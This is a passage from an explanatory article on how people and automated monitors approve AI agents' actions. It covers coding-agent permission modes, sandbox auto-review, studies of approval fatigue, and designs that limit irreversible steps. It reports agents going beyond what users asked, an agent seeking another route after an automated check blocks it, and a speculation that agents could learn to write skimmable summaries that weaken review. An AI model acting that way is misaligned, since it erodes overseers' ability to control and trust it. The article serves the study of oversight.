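| Mark the date in the team calendar | Easy to undo, but colleagues will see it | Reported |
| Send the caterer a list of staff allergies | Health data that nobody can recall | Waits for approval |
| Pay the venue a £600 deposit | Money that the venue may not refund | Waits for approval |
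| Delete last year's files permanently | Irreversible, and "clear out" may have meant "archive" | Waits for approval |

OpenAI's *Computer use*, a guide for developers, makes similar distinctions. Agents should always ask immediately before deleting data, paying, or sending messages on the user's behalf. Permission in the original request can be enough for moving files or logging in to a site. Users must complete a few steps themselves, such as the final step of changing a password.

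Under the guide, an agent should finish all the safe work first and ask only when the next action is risky. Typing sensitive data into a form counts as sending it, so the office agent has to ask before it fills in the caterer's form, not when it is about to press "submit". It can combine several well-defined requests, such as to pay the deposit and send the allergy list, in one message that gives the amount, the recipients and the data.

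Designers can also avoid the need to ask for approval by changing the action. If deleted files stay in a recycle bin for 30 days, the agent can delete files without asking first and report it afterwards. A spending limit in the payment system, like the limits of authority on the armed drone, would stop a £6,000 deposit even if the manager approved it without looking.

### How coding agents divide actions

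Programmers were the first to use agents on a large scale, so the best data come from coding agents. Anthropic's agent, Claude Code, has several settings, which Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* describes. These are the main ones:

| Mode | What runs without asking the user |
|---|---|
| Manual | Reading |
| Accept edits | Reading, editing files and simple file commands in the project folder |
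| Auto | Almost everything that a second AI model does not block |
| Bypass permissions | Almost everything, with no check |

In auto mode, a second model reviews nearly all of the agent's actions other than reading and most edits inside the project folder. By default, it blocks actions such as releasing software to customers, mass deletion from cloud storage, and irreversibly destroying files that existed before the session. The agent then looks for another approach. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, it goes back to asking the user. Anthropic introduced this mode in March 2026 and made it the default for individual and team subscribers in August.

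OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, relies more on a sandbox, a restricted area in which code can run but cannot change files elsewhere or reach the network. The agent needs permission only to go outside it. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, give an illustrative breakdown of 10,000 actions at OpenAI:

- 9,280 ran inside the sandbox without review.
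- 720 needed permission, and a second AI agent approved 713 of them.
- The second agent refused seven. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the refusals and asked the user about the other three.

With manual approval, users would have had to answer all 720 requests. Cursor, which makes another coding tool, reports that its automated check blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews, and that about 7% of chats include at least one interruption.

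Much of this workload depends on where the sandbox's boundary is. OpenAI's *Auto-review* advises users who get too many harmless requests to redraw the boundary, for example by adding one folder that the agent often needs. It warns against broad exceptions such as allowing every command that starts with "python", because a Python program can do nearly anything.

### When approval becomes a habit

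Claude Code users approve 97% of requests to run individual actions, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). That figure alone does not prove carelessness, because a perfect reviewer would also approve 97% if 3 requests in 100 were bad.

To measure attention, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for what they believed was an ordinary coding study. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it, while the automated check blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more requests.

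The decline suggests that clicking became habitual, although testers who click quickly may also be the ones who reach 50 requests. The testers also had less to lose than real users because they were not working on their own projects. Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users choose their mode, so differences in their work could explain part of that gap.

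Approval requests are often hard to judge, even for an attentive user. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and users' files, and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, users had switched on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of requests per session. In 31, the request showed a command but not its effect on the files. Interviews with software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) suggest that delivery pressure also leads people to approve requests, so a long record of approvals may not mean that the user trusts the agent more.

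Habit may also affect people who review finished work. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 repeat reviewers through 11,429 reviews of code changes written by AI agents. Between the first and last tenth of each person's reviews, the approval rate rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, while comments per review fell by 22%. The approval rate for changes written by people fell over the same period in the same projects.

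Yu and colleagues think habit explains this better than justified trust does. But they had no measure of the code's quality, and the agents received updates during the study, so the code may have improved and deserved more approvals and fewer comments. Anthropic's experiment is stronger evidence because the planted command was dangerous no matter how good the agent had become.

### Does oversight wear out the overseer?

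Mitchell and colleagues go further and argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". Users have to finish their own work while supervising an agent that produces more text than they can read. They begin to approve without checking and, as in Bainbridge's irony of automation, lose the skill to judge the work. If developers then train agents on those approvals, the agents may learn to write confident summaries that are easy to skim, which would weaken oversight further.

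The paper reviews earlier research and contains no new experiment. Its evidence for approval fatigue is better than its evidence for lost skill, which comes largely from users' own accounts and from other kinds of automation and AI use, such as writing essays with a chatbot. No study it describes measures whether people's judgement declines over months of approving agents' actions.

One objection is that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that users evaluate a search engine's results but have to authorise an agent's actions. This difference may make adapting harder, but it does not show that people cannot adapt.

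Their remedies are useful even if the decline turns out to be small. Several, such as planted errors and regular practice without AI, would also suit radiologists and recruiters. For agents, the paper also suggests that users review related actions in batches and take breaks. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that measuring reviewers' attention is a form of workplace surveillance, and that employers could use the data to judge performance.

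A three-month study by Faas and colleagues tested how much a better interface can help university tutors review an AI assistant's conversations with students. Each tutor had to review at least five conversations a week. The researchers sat in on twelve weekly meetings, held two workshops and gave out four questionnaires. After the first workshop, they added features that let tutors filter conversations, share them with colleagues, save them for later, message students, and receive comments on their own feedback. They also updated the assistant itself, for the only time in the study.

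Tutors most valued the sharing page and the filter, which let them choose more interesting conversations, but they still found the work repetitive. They also gave contradictory feedback, because nobody had decided how the assistant ought to behave. One tutor criticised a behaviour in one chat and its opposite in another. Someone in charge has to set a standard before a screen can display it. In the office example, the manager cannot find out from any approval screen whether company policy allows staff health data to go to a caterer.

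The tutors used the new screen for only about three weeks, and the study measured how they experienced the work rather than how many errors they caught. They also reviewed conversations afterwards instead of approving actions beforehand, so the results apply better to someone who reads an agent's weekly log than to the manager deciding on a deposit.

### Fewer approvals, or approval of every consequential action

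The best argument for asking a person about every consequential action is that users know what they meant. When Anthropic tested its automated check on 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted, the check missed 17%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the check had identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as permitted by the user's earlier words. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to the systems that run a live service.

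The argument against frequent approval requests is that people get into the habit of approving without checking, which makes approval useless. Frequent requests also lead some users to switch the safeguards off, as Trębacz and colleagues found at OpenAI. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) opposes rules that would require approval of every action. It reports that new users let Claude Code run without manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupt it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%, which Anthropic interprets as active monitoring. But users most often interrupted to supply missing technical information or corrections (32%), or because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). Users also can't interrupt in time to stop a payment that takes a second.

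The two positions are closer than they seem, because few actions are irreversible. Anthropic estimates that 0.8% of the actions its customers' agents take are irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. An agent that asked for approval only before those actions would make about four requests in a session of 500 actions. If it asked before every action that leaves the sandbox, it would make 36, at OpenAI's rate of 7.2%. These rates come from different products, and a designer would also require approval for some reversible actions that involve sensitive data, but the number of requests would still be manageable.

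Reducing the number of approval requests is not enough. Yan had 113 people without a software background supervise a simulated day of 18 actions, including seven that went beyond what the user had asked for. One group was asked to approve each action, one relied on an automated check, and one wrote rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. The published figures imply that the groups blocked about 60%, 54% and 40% of the excessive actions, respectively. The group that wrote rules did worst, even though its rules reduced requests from 18 to about 11. Its members had chosen "ask me" for 114 of their 140 rules, and then approved most of the excessive actions when asked.

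Yan's participants did much better with approval than Anthropic's testers, but the participants saw only 18 requests, in plain language. More than a third of those requests were excessive, which often reminded the participants to be careful. Dangerous requests are rarer in real use. The comparison still suggests that people can review a short series of requests if they understand the consequences.

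People may also pay more attention to larger decisions. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents, compared with 3% of its requests to take single actions. Users may reject many of those plans as a matter of taste rather than because they see danger, and the agent may depart from a plan they approved, so approval of a plan cannot replace a request for approval just before an irreversible step.

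For routine commands, the evidence favours an automated check. In Anthropic's experiment, the testers caught only six dangerous commands that the check missed, so using both would have caught 943 of 1,053 instead of 937. For the few actions that are irreversible, expose private data or depend on what the user meant, adding a person's approval to the automated check is worth the interruption. The office agent's designers could test whether that approval works by planting a request to send the allergy list to the wrong company. If most managers approve it, the designers should restrict the list to approved recipients instead of adding another warning.
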